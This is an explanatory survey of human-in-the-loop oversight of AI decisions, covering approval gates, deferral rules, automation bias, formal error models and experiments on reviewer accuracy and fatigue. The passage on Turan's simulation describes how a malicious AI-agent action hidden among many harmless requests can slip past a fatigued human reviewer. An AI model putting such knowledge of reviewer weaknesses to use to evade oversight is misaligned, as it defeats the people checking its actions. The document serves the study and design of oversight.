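# Human-in-the-Loop AI Decision-Making: How Well People Handle Edge Cases, and Whether Anyone Tests It

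## What a human-in-the-loop architecture is and why edge cases matter

In a human-in-the-loop architecture, a person must act before an AI system's output takes effect, or decides the cases that the system refers to them. For example, a radiologist signs a report that software has drafted, or a programmer clicks "approve" before a coding assistant deletes a file. The purpose is to stop the system's errors before they do harm. Hospitals, banks, courts and software companies use such arrangements, and several laws call for some form of human oversight.

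The argument for putting a person in the loop is strongest for edge cases, which are rare, unlike the data used to build the system, or dependent on facts or values the system lacks. On routine cases, a well-tested system may be right more often than the person checking it, in which case the check takes time and adds little. On an edge case, the person may have knowledge that the system lacks, but whether people use that knowledge well is an empirical question.

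*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's labels and corrections are used to train a model. The machine-learning sense concerns how engineers build a system, while the other two concern a system already in use, where organisations offer the human check as a safeguard.

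### In the loop and on the loop

Common definitions of "human in the loop" are loose. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical one, under which some human input remains in the decision process "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) draw a sharper distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no output can take effect, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system carries on by default, but the person could prevent or change the output, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

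Two neighbouring levels on an older scale of automation show the difference between requiring human approval and allowing a human veto. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead. If the computer gets an edge case wrong while the person is busy or asleep, it waits for approval at level five but makes the error at level six.

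The same person can be in the loop for some decisions and on the loop for others. In Baum and Laux's example, a car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, but reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects. Its emergency braking is too fast for anyone to correct, though someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

People can also supervise a system's aggregate results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from what it calls systemic oversight, such as a designer watching many cases for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. The designer can retrain or redesign the system. Aggregate figures can reveal a fault that no reviewer of single cases would notice, such as worse results for one group of patients. But they come too late to help the current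 patient, and a single unusual case barely changes the average.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found near-universal agreement that in-the-loop is the current default and a wide expectation that people will move onto the loop. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and released step by step as confidence in the system grew. One difficulty is that confidence grows mostly out of ordinary cases, and a year without problems is weak evidence of how the system would handle an event that comes once in five years.

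### Four working arrangements

At an approval gate, the system stops until a person accepts or rejects its proposal. For example, an AI assistant might ask its user before sending an email. The gate's great advantage is that a person reviews every case, but most of the proposals they review will be fine. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for what results, when users who approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

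Deferral uses human attention more sparingly. The system decides the cases in which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person, much as a mail-sorting machine reads most addresses and sends the illegible envelopes to a clerk. The clerk decides where those envelopes go but never sees the others, so deferral depends on the confidence score. If the machine misreads an address with high confidence, the envelope goes to the wrong town.

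Under monitoring with power to override, the system acts and a person watches. An example is a driver using adaptive cruise control with a foot near the brake. An override is any decision by the person that departs from what the system recommends or does. When monitoring, the person has to notice without being prompted that an override is needed, and then act quickly.

In review on appeal, a person checks a decision only after someone affected by it objects. For example, a bank's software declines a loan, the applicant appeals, and an employee reviews the application. This can be an efficient way to find edge cases, because applicants often know a fact the software lacked. But the cases it finds are unrepresentative, because people who wrongly got a loan do not appeal, and neither do people who never learn that software made the decision or who have no energy for a dispute.

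A person can also review an AI's output after its release without waiting for a complaint. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studied tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI and gave structured feedback on its answers. The students had already received those answers, so the tutors could improve only later ones. Baum and Laux would treat the same review differently if it took place before release, because what matters to them is whether the person can still stop the particular output, however long the review takes.

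### Three kinds of edge case

Some edge cases are rare inputs, such as a scan showing a type of implant missing from the training images, or a combination of sensor readings nobody has recorded. The system extrapolates from cases that do not resemble the new one. The reviewer may never have seen such a case either, and would then have to reason from general knowledge of anatomy or machinery.

Some edge cases look ordinary to the system and are odd only because of a fact it never receives. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) models such facts as "private context", because people often have information that is not available to any algorithm. In the model, the algorithm can also have information that the person lacks. A medical algorithm, for example, may draw on a patient's whole genome, which no doctor could survey. A doctor who gets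 a strange recommendation therefore cannot tell from its strangeness alone whether the algorithm is wrong or has better data. Missing facts also undermine deferral, in which the system passes a case to a person when its confidence is low. Because nothing in the input is unusual, the system's confidence stays high and the case never goes to a person.

The remaining kind is a conflict over values that the system's target, the quantity it predicts or maximises, does not capture. A parole tool may accurately estimate the chance of a new offence, but a board may still think that a prisoner with a dying parent should go home. Neither better prediction nor any later outcome could settle that disagreement, because the board was not disputing the forecast. Adjudication, in which an expert rules on who was right, must then rest on a view of what the decision was for.

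*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recognises that people want overrides because they distrust an algorithm's accuracy or worry about what it omits, and argues that overrides fix neither problem. If policymakers trust an algorithm so little that they want people to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. This argument is strong when the algorithm repeatedly omits the same consideration, since someone can then add it or withdraw the system. The argument is weaker when a case depends on a one-off fact that nobody thought to collect.

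### The broken leg

The classic example of a missing fact comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgments with simple formulas. In the version retold in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), an actuarial table gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the movies on any Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the estimate to nearly zero. The table doesn't include the injury, which is obviously relevant and outweighs everything the table does include.

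Recht's account of why formulas usually win also shows why the leg is special. Among people with the same recorded data, let *q* be the fraction for whom the outcome occurs. A rule that uses only those data must give them all the same prediction, *p*. If the score is the squared error, the group's average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best prediction is therefore the past rate, provided the future resembles the past. An expert with the same data cannot beat a well-kept table of past rates on average. The expert can do better only by using information outside the table, or where the table is badly made or out of date.

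Meehl warned that people see too many broken legs. In his book, he answers a clinician who insists on an exception with "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". The rational response is to count how often the clinician is right when claiming an exception, and to ignore the claims if they do worse than the table. Under squared error, predicting zero for one of Glotz's Fridays reduces the error by 0.81 compared with the table if his leg is broken, and increases it by 0.81 on average if his leg is fine. Someone who calls exceptions this way therefore has to be right half the time to match the table's accuracy.

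There was evidence for the warning in 1954. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's summary of a study by Melton, in which fourteen counsellors and a two-variable formula forecast the first-year grades of 543 students. Each counsellor had a long interview with the student and test results that the formula did not use, but the formula's average error was significantly smaller. Eleven counsellors did worse than the formula, and the other three did better by margins too small to be significant. When counsellors knew the formula's prediction, they tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though this result was of borderline significance. However, poor forecasters who had the table caught up with the good ones.

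Most later comparisons had similar results. Recht cites a review of 136 predictions in which clinicians were substantially better in under 6 per cent. But these scores are averages over all cases, so they do not show how well people handle edge cases. A person who was excellent on rare exceptions and slightly worse on everything else would still score lower overall.

The direct evidence on overrides is mixed. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites several experiments in which people's overrides did more harm than good. But in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was a wrong estimate of risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. So some people can recognise some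 of the cases a tool gets wrong.

### What the check changes and what it needs

Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a control and safety layer within a larger system of risk management. A human check is a structural response to risk because it lets a person stop a decision before it takes effect, without changing the model. A hospital can therefore add a check to software that it bought and cannot retrain, even before anyone knows what errors the software will make.

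A human-in-the-loop architecture gives a person a position in the decision process and power over the decision. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but isn't an overseer. An overseer needs to be prepared for the task and able to intervene. Gaube and colleagues add that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

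Their framework breaks a working check into preconditions, from the availability of information to the feasibility of an intervention. Put in terms of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the main ones are these:

- The case reaches the person in time. If the tool scores a scan as low-risk and the hospital reads low-risk scans last, the radiologist may see the bleed hours too late.
- The person can see the error. A bare probability gives the radiologist nothing to check; the image and the patient's history do.
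- The person knows something useful. Here independence matters as much as expertise. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician whose sense of danger has, over long use, taken the shape of the warning system's own model. That clinician can still override the system but has less of a second opinion to offer.
- The person has the time and authority to act, and there is something effective to do. A long queue, a target for scans per hour or a rule that only the vendor may alter the output can each defeat a radiologist who has correctly spotted the mistake.

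All of these conditions have to hold at once. Giving a reviewer more authority achieves nothing if they cannot see the error, and an excellent display doesn't help if the case never reaches them. Which condition fails tends to depend on the kind of edge case. When facts are missing, the case often never reaches a reviewer because the system has no reason to flag it. When values conflict, the problem is more likely to be authority, since an organisation that judges its staff by the system's target will record a justified departure from that target as a mistake.

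### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Even a well-placed reviewer can rely on the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a driver follows satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion is people's tendency to disregard a machine's output after seeing it make a mistake, even when that output is more accurate than their own judgment. For example, a driver stops using the navigation after one bad route and then gets stuck in traffic it would have avoided.

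Automation bias lowers the catch rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer corrects. Algorithm aversion raises the harmful override rate, the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because someone who rejected every output would let no errors through but would be useless. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove automation bias, since a careful reviewer of a very good system will nearly always agree with it.

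Reducing one kind of reviewer error can increase the other. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, or picking out a meaningful cue from background noise. A reviewer who objects more readily without getting better at telling good outputs from bad will catch more errors but also wrongly override more correct outputs. A warning to "be more sceptical" has this effect. Better information or more skill lets the reviewer catch more errors without overriding more correct outputs. The person and the system may then do better together than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity.

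### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation tends to erode operators' skill, as the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation*. Her examples were chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where a human operator was to take over in abnormal conditions. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that includes handling the hardest moments.

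The operator is out of practice when those moments come. Manual skill fades with disuse, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may control the process like a beginner, overcorrecting so that it swings around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people easily recall only what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators on manual plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Yet a takeover usually means something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than average.

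Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem arises when the computer has the job because human judgment was not good enough for it. The human monitor then has no clear standard for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept, and Bainbridge calls the task impossible.

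The argument applies most strongly to rare inputs, where the reviewer needs practised skill in a situation that hardly ever arises. It applies less when the reviewer only needs to supply facts the software lacks. Even after years of using the software, a nurse can learn things by talking to a patient, as long as the hospital still sends nurses to the bedside. Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to current AI agents, and argue that prolonged use degrades the abilities people need to supervise them.

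Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or else time on a simulator. Neither remedy is complete, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and training for one has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge also advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. At one automated plant, managers had to be present through the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Bainbridge connected this with the value of skill to operators, who know that they can take over if they keep it. On this account, spending on operator practice is most needed for the most successful systems, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

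## Formal models of when a human check reduces errors

A person who checks an AI's output can remove errors but can also add them. Which effect is larger depends on three rates. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the catch rate among those errors, and *h* the harmful override rate among the correct outputs. The errors left after review are those the person missed plus those the person introduced:

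final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*h*

Without review, the error rate is simply *e*. Review therefore helps only if the errors removed, *ec*, outnumber the errors added, (1 − *e*)*h*. Rearranging gives the condition

*c*/*h* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. When the AI is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, there are four correct outputs per error, so the catch rate must be more than four times the harmful override rate. The required multiple is about 32 at an error rate of 3 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. It rises as the AI improves because the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. If the AI is 99 per cent accurate, a reviewer who catches half its errors must spoil fewer than about one in 200 correct outputs to reduce errors overall.

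A human check reduces errors only if, among the overrides that change whether the output is right, more than half correct a mistake. The same break-even point applies to anyone who lowers the forecast for Professor Glotz because they suspect he has a broken leg.

An error counts as caught only if the reviewer replaces it with the right answer. In practice, the ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate can be low. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos flagged 44 per cent of planted errors and 10 per cent of correct outputs. At those rates, correcting every flagged output would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than about 18.5 per cent of cases.

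A high catch rate can also mislead if it is reported without the share of correct answers the reviewer rejects. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives an example with AI reviewers rather than people. A model reviewing its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the correct answers, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but improved accuracy significantly. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for the self-reviewer.

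### Skill and caution

Reviewers can raise the ratio *c*/*h* by stepping in less often. Signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to human oversight, can show by how much. Suppose that a reviewer's suspicion of correct outputs follows a bell curve, and that suspicion of errors follows the same curve moved up by two standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width). A reviewer who steps in at one standard deviation above the average for correct outputs catches 84 per cent of errors and spoils 16 per cent of correct outputs, a ratio of about 5. At two standard deviations, the reviewer catches 50 per cent of errors and spoils 2.3 per cent of correct outputs, a ratio of 22. At three, the figures are 16 and 0.135 per cent, a ratio of about 118.

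Only the most cautious of these policies improves on an AI with a 1 per cent error rate, and it lowers the rate only to about 0.975 per cent. With a very accurate system, better evidence therefore helps more than caution alone. A visible broken leg is far stronger evidence than ordinary suspicion, and a reviewer who acts only on evidence that strong can lower the error rate even if they catch only a small share of the AI's errors.

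### The cost of errors and of checking

The condition treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they are not. If letting an error through is fifty times as harmful as a needless override, the threshold for an AI with a 1 per cent error rate falls from 99 to about 2. Requiring human approval for an AI's file deletions might therefore be worthwhile even if it increases the number of wrong decisions, as long as most of the new mistakes are refusals of harmless deletions.

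Checking also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) weighs the cost of review against the cost of errors to decide whether a person should look at a field that software has read from a document. Let *q* be the chance that the field is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *k* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that the field is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the field costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average and reviewing it costs *k* + *rL*, so review is cheaper only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *k*/*L*. As an invented example, suppose a review costs £2 and leaves 1 per cent of fields wrong. If an error costs £100, a person should look at any field that is less than 97 per cent likely to be correct. If an error costs £1,000, the threshold rises to 98.8 per cent, and if it costs £2, review is never cheaper. A single confidence threshold for a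 whole form will therefore usually be wrong for some fields, because an error in the payment amount and a misspelt street name have different costs.

The catch rate also depends on how long the person looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an error stays hidden shrinks exponentially with time. In the paper's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if the AI is wrong in more than 5/(600 − 10) of drafts, or about 0.85 per cent.

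Above that threshold, a worker who checks for the optimal time lets errors through in 0.85 per cent of drafts, whatever the AI's error rate. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of drafts, the worker checks each for about twelve minutes. If it is wrong in 2 per cent, a little over four minutes gives the same result. A better AI therefore saves time without making the finished work more accurate, until it is so good that the worker should stop checking.

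In this model, when the AI errs in more than 8.5 per cent of drafts, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the total time, including later repairs, rises by 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested this prediction only on an AI reviewer. When given an error rate a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

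The model assumes every repair is sound, so it leaves out harmful overrides and overstates the benefit of the human check. It does give a useful figure for when to stop checking: someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the AI's error rate is below the threshold. Even that would be weak evidence about edge cases, because a kind of case that turns up once in a thousand drafts has a 70 per cent chance of not appearing in the 352.

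### Reviewing everything or deferring some cases

This invented example shows how much the effect of a human check depends on which cases the person sees. An AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 300 wrong. Under full review, a person checks all 10,000, catches 20 per cent of the errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of the correct outputs. Under deferral, the system sends the person only 500 cases, which contain 180 of the errors. With more time for each case, the person catches 70 per cent of those errors and wrongly changes 4 per cent of the correct outputs among the 500.

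| Arrangement | Errors the reviewer missed | Correct outputs the reviewer spoiled | Errors no person saw | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Review of all 10,000 cases | 240 | 97 | 0 | 337 |
| Deferral of 500 cases | 54 | 13 | 120 | 187 |

Full review increases the number of errors because the reviewer's ratio of 20 is below the bar of 32. Deferral removes more than a third of the errors, even though the reviewer's ratio is lower, at 17.5, because 36 per cent of the deferred cases are errors, which lowers the bar to 1.8. Even if the reviewer of those 500 cases were no more attentive than the one who read all 10,000, the total number of errors would fall to 267.

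The benefit of a human check depends on how well the system's uncertainty estimates identify its mistakes, and accuracy does not measure this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI agents whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching a reliability target of 76 per cent required people to review 39.2 per cent of one agent's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

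### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

A system that defers some cases needs a rule for choosing them. The pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow gave the classic one in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The system estimates the probability of each possible answer to an input and picks the most likely one, which has probability *p* and therefore a 1 − *p* chance of being wrong. Declining to answer carries a fixed penalty *d*, expressed as a fraction of the penalty for an error. The system should answer when 1 − *p* is less than *d* and otherwise reject the case, which in practice usually means handing it to a person.

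*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to a yes-or-no question with *d* = 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. A lower *d* means more rejections and fewer errors, and for any given error rate no other rule rejects fewer cases. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from how many cases the system rejects at different thresholds, because an answer to a case exactly at the threshold has a known probability of being wrong.

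All of this assumes the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best when the system estimates them wrongly, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Chow's rule also sets a fixed cost for rejection, which amounts to assuming that whoever takes over is equally good at every kind of case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, drop that assumption and call the result "learning to defer". They imagine a system that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the system should decide them despite its low confidence. And if the doctor is more biased than the system against a group of patients, the system should defer less often for that group.

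*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that, when all errors count equally, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right on this kind of input as the system's best answer. Suppose a system is 70 per cent sure of a diagnosis, and radiologists get 60 per cent of such scans right. With a rejection cost of 0.2, Chow's rule defers any case in which the system is less than 80 per cent sure, so it defers this one, while learning to defer keeps it. If the system is 90 per cent sure and radiologists get 97 per cent of such scans right, Chow's rule keeps the case, while learning to defer sends it to a radiologist even though the system is quite confident.

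To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to its list of possible answers. Training always rewards the true answer, and it also rewards "defer" on examples the expert got right. The system learns to classify and to defer at the same time, so it can specialise. In one illustration, cases fall into a large group and a small one, the expert is perfect on the large group, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained by itself tries to fit both groups and probably fits neither. One trained jointly with the deferral rule can leave the large group to the expert and fit the small group well.

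These methods need data that few organisations have: a record of what the person decided in many cases with known right answers. Edge cases are scarce there by definition. The experiments behind these methods have also relied heavily on simulated experts. Madras and colleagues describe their data as "semi-synthetic". Mozannar and Sontag used some real people's image labels, but their experts for chest X-rays were synthetic. The results show that the methods work if people behave like the simulated experts.

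### Confident errors

In the worked example, 120 errors never reached a person. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the system's confidence scores. The system kept 9,500 cases and got 1.3 per cent of them wrong, so if it gave each a confidence score of 98.7 per cent, its scores were right on average. Professor Glotz's table was also right on average, but it was wrong about the Friday when he had a broken leg.

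How much people can gain from better deferral depends on the kind of edge case. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the system cannot tell the possible answers apart, from novelty rejection, for inputs too unlike the training data. A classifier may give a confident wrong answer on a rare input, such as a scan with an unfamiliar implant, but a separate filter that measures how unusual the scan is could still send it to a radiologist. Confidence scores alone would not do this reliably, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that a rejection rule based on such scores is only as good as the scores.

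Cases with missing facts are harder to flag for human review. If a missing fact affects many cases, the outcomes of similar-looking cases will vary and the system's confidence will drop, as it should. If the fact is rare, confidence stays high and a novelty filter finds nothing unusual either. Learning to defer helps only where the person's advantage follows a pattern in the data available to the system. The system might learn that doctors at one clinic usually know more than their patients' records show, and defer that clinic's cases. But it cannot identify a single patient whose record lacks a crucial fact, or a one-off conflict over values.

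Reviewing the remaining 9,500 cases too could easily add more errors than it removes. They contain 120 errors and 9,380 correct outputs, so reviewers must fix errors at more than about 78 times the rate at which they spoil correct outputs. A reviewer who catches 20 per cent of errors and spoils 1 per cent of correct outputs would fix 24 cases and break 94. Confident errors are the hardest to remove by general review because they are sparse among correct outputs. Evidence from outside the system helps when it points to a particular case, as an applicant's appeal does.

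### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

Deferral can gain only from cases in which the person and the AI make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give names to the quantities involved. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share in which the human is wrong and the AI is right. If a router (the rule that picks whose answer to use) sends some cases to the human, the combined accuracy is

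AI accuracy + share of cases routed to the human from the opportunity − share routed to the human from the risk

A perfect router would use the human's answer in every opportunity case and in no risk case. Its accuracy is the ceiling, which equals the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. Always using the human's answer would add the whole opportunity and subtract the whole risk. This restates the condition at the start of this section, where the opportunity corresponds to *ec* and the risk to (1 − *e*)*h*.

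A router that chooses between the human's answer and the AI's can improve on the more accurate of the two by at most the smaller of two quantities, called opportunity and risk. Opportunity is what the router can gain when the AI is more accurate, by using the human's answer to correct the AI's errors. Risk is what it can gain when the human is more accurate, by using the AI's answer where the AI would have done better. Complementarity therefore requires the human and the AI each to be right in some cases where the other is wrong.

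Shi and colleagues measured these quantities on 3,957 questions about AI safety tasks, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people, working without AI help, reached 62.5 per cent accuracy by majority or plurality vote, and the AI model Claude Sonnet reached 65.3 per cent. The opportunity was 12.7 per cent and the risk 15.5 per cent, so the ceiling was 78.0 per cent, well above what either the groups or the AI achieved alone. People tended to fail on the same questions as the AI, which lowered the ceiling. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 62.5 per cent of the AI's 34.7 per cent error rate, or about 21.7 per cent.

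Actual routers fell far short of the ceiling, partly because the confidence signals were weak. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and method, even the router that did best on the test questions averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better single source. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Adjusting the scores to match average accuracy did not necessarily make them better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Shi and colleagues also note that routing by confidence may keep confidently wrong answers away from human review.

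We can infer little about more accurate systems from the size of the opportunity here, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, so that both the human and the AI could contribute. The opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate. If an AI is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, even a perfect router with an all-knowing human could raise accuracy by only three percentage points.

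### When reviewers tire

The models so far assume that the reviewer's abilities stay the same however many cases there are. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls with workload. An AI coding agent proposes actions, such as deleting a file or deploying software, and a guard program scores each one for risk. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a limit, called the capacity. Each review beyond that limit lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action after 45 reviews and a 20 per cent chance after 65.

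Escalating more actions then means that fewer dangerous ones slip past the guard unseen, but the reviewer becomes less likely to stop those that arrive late. Turan ran the model on 125 deliberately difficult actions and found that escalating more than a certain share made the system less safe. With a capacity of 25, the safest setting escalated 64 per cent of the actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57 per cent through. With a capacity of 50, the safest setting escalated 72 per cent and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when everything was escalated.

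Turan stresses that this is a simulation, not a study of people. Turan chose the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to any real reviewer's record, and the result follows from that choice. If reliability fell only slightly with each review, escalating everything could still be safest. The simulated reviewer is also perfect when fresh and gets no rest during the run. One person labelled the actions as safe or dangerous. When AI models playing three different reviewer personas labelled the same actions, they agreed only moderately, so a real reviewer's catch rate would depend partly on whose labels one used. The model shows that sending more actions to a human could sometimes be the less cautious option.

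An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let the attack succeed 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless requests. A guard that escalated 26 per cent kept the success rate at zero until about 100 harmless requests, after which its reviewer tired too.

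Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's model, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines, and only the cases sent to that person add to the fatigue. Each deferral therefore affects how useful the next will be, so late in a session the system may keep a hard case that it would have passed on earlier. The method was more accurate than standard ways of learning to defer, but it was again tested with simulated people.

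There is evidence that experts' performance changes over a working day, though it does not come from people checking AI. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly called healthy, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per cent of healthy cases. If a reviewer's harmful override rate *h* rose in the same proportion while the catch rate *c* stayed the same, *c*/*h* would fall by almost two-fifths. Mou and colleagues' system adjusts to the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers rather than assuming a particular fatigue curve. It has that record only for deferred cases, and only after someone has verified the answers.

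Hiring more reviewers raises capacity, but demand can still exceed it, as when many driverless cars need help from remote staff at once. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) treats the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the effort per item, and points out that hiring adds capacity at best linearly, while the load can compound. A more accurate AI can still leave reviewers with more errors to find. If its error rate halves while its output triples, the number of errors rises by half.

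When people can review only a fixed number of cases and all errors are equally serious, the best cases to send them are those in which a person is most likely to improve on the system's answer. These are not always the cases in which the system is least confident. With several reviewers, it also matters who gets which case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) estimates from past decisions how likely each expert is to be right about a given case, and assigns cases within a limit on each person's workload.

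## Laboratory experiments on catching AI errors

In ordinary work, it is hard to measure how often reviewers correct an AI's errors and how often they wrongly override its correct outputs, because nobody knows the right answers at the time. In a laboratory, researchers can use cases with known answers and control what the AI tells participants. They can also compare people working alone, the AI working alone, and people and the AI working together.

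### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It reported the results as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the usual spread of scores. On average, people with AI performed much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person and the AI performed better alone (*g* = −0.23).

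Many studies compare people using AI with people working without it, but not with the AI alone. These studies can show that AI helps doctors, but measuring whether a human check reduces the AI's errors also requires the AI's score without that check.

The losses were in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and accepting or rejecting an AI's output is such a task. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive (*g* = 0.19). This effect was not significantly different from zero, but it was significantly higher than the effect for decision tasks.

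It mattered more whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI alone was better, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds, and people used the same interface for both tasks. On hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was four percentage points below the AI alone. On birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer.

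If that is right, human checks on ordinary decisions should become less useful as AI starts to outperform the reviewers. The evidence on newer systems fits this so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, and in those comparisons people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The newest models are probably underrepresented because the analysis included only peer-reviewed work.

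Results varied widely around these averages. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), for example, radiologists and an AI model each became more accurate with the other's support. Looking separately at the cases the AI got wrong helps show how people handle edge cases.

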